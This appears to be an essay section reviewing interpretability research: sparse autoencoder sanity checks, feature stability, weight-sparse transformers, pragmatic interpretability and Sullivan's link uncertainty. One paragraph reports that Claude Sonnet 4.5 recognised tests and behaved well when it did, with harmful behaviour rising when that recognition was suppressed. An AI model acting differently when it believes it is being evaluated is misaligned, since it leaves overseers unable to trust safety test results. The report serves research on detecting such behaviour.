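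A feature's clear meaning is weak evidence that it reflects something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored each feature by how well a language model's description of it predicted which words would activate it. For the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones, although a model with random weights has learned nothing.

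Heap and colleagues think the text itself may explain this. Any particular word or topic is rare, and a random network may preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find it. However, they found that features in later layers of trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, as abstract concepts would, while most features in random models stayed tied to one word or a few.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features an autoencoder should recover. In their more realistic version, some features were common and most were rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth type recovered 43% of the features.

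They also trained autoencoders on real language models with one part fixed at random values, or held close to them. These scored nearly as well as normal ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions predict when features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A few features are enough to detect a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing features changes one fact and spares others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

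The last row matters most for circuit tracing because it weakens the argument that interventions prove the features are real. Changing "Texas" to "California" can work with many different sets of features, as long as they cover the right part of the model's activity. The Sacramento result is good evidence that the model has an intermediate step for the state, but much weaker evidence that the 30 million features are the model's own parts.

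### A partial answer on stability

Defenders of autoencoders reply that most features that fail to recur are unimportant. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did.

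Deleting unstable features did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four of them for every stable one. The unstable features were also more often about superficial things, such as word fragments. Although they didn't recur individually, together they covered much the same part of the activations in every run, just as different pairs of axes can be drawn on the same sheet of paper.

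Kalman found the same freedom in linear systems. In language models, it means a claim about a group of features can be sound even if claims about its individual features are not. This fits Anthropic's practice of grouping features by hand, though Gerasimov and colleagues studied autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders. GPT-2 is also an easier case than Llama, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger sets of features.

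More training data helps up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens as a reference. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference's, compared with 29% for an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens.

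They also proved that the features of two such autoencoders converge as the data grow, provided several conditions hold. One is that the best possible set of features is unique, apart from their order. More data can bring an autoencoder closer to a best set, but if several sets are equally good, more data won't determine which one it learns.

### Training models that are simpler inside

Another response is to change the model instead of the method. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) argue that a circuit made of substitute parts may partly reflect the researchers' choice of parts. They trained small models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000. Each unit then has only a few connections, so a person can trace them by eye.

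For 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest part of the substitute model that could still do the task. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer records the position and kind of the opening mark, and attention later copies the kind to the end of the string.

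Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2. Two in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

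A built-up model should pass this kind of test, because nothing in the circuit's success on short lists suggested the failure. Later work supports the approach at a finer scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that researchers can state and check, one weight at a time, the meaning of a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary model.

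Gao and colleagues say that these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The researchers also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one by training "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. The results are preliminary. The sparse model is still a substitute, so even if its circuits are clear, researchers have to show that the ordinary model works the same way. A small circuit also may not be the only one that fits, since even a tiny exclusive-or network had tens of thousands of readings.

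### Judging explanations by their use

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team had measured progress by how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations with few features, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it expected detectors built from autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but on the whole they didn't.

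The team now starts with a task that has a measurable result and some connection to safety, and tries simple methods first. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, which found a 0% rate of harmful behaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the team's change of approach, Nanda (2025) stressed that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

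This largely avoids the problem of rival mechanisms, as does accepting any useful explanation of the exclusive-or network. But the 8% is informative only if subtracting the direction stops the model from recognising tests and doesn't make it behave worse for some unrelated reason. That is still a claim about the mechanism, though a much smaller one than a full account of the model.

Some readers thought the team was giving up too much. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, so a field that demands a measurable use may miss its most important discoveries. The team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time and doesn't say it should stop, but argues that researchers easily fool themselves without tasks that measure usefulness. The random models that score as well as trained ones support this argument.

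### Is opacity the real problem?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan questions whether people need to see inside a network. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that when a network fails to help people understand its subject, the usual cause is a lack of evidence connecting the network to that subject, not the network's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

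She compares such networks with a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which people move house if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods in the model. Anyone can learn from this without knowing how a programmer wrote the simulation. But the model explains the divisions in a real city only if there is evidence that people there moved for that reason.

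Networks differ in the same way. One network she discusses sorts photographs of moles into harmless ones and skin cancers. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can add to what they understand. Another network, which is equally opaque, supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. It can add much less to our understanding, because there is no comparable evidence about what connects facial appearance to sexual orientation.

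Sullivan's argument survives the objection that the link sometimes depends on what is inside the network. Doctors often photograph suspicious moles next to a ruler, so a network might learn to detect rulers. Looking inside the network could reveal this, but so could cropping the rulers out of the photographs and testing it again, which needs no access to its weights. The doctors need evidence about the link, whether or not it comes from looking inside.

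Her argument applies differently when the network itself is the subject. For someone who wants to know how Claude adds 36 and 59, and not just the sum, Anthropic's substitute is the model and Claude is what it should explain. The link between the substitute and Claude could be weak even if every feature in the substitute had a clear label. The evidence for a link is fairly good for the last-digit path, because altering one feature in Claude itself changed its output from 1995 to 1998. The graph for the question about the Second World War is just as easy to read, but it leaves out how Claude chose the answer.
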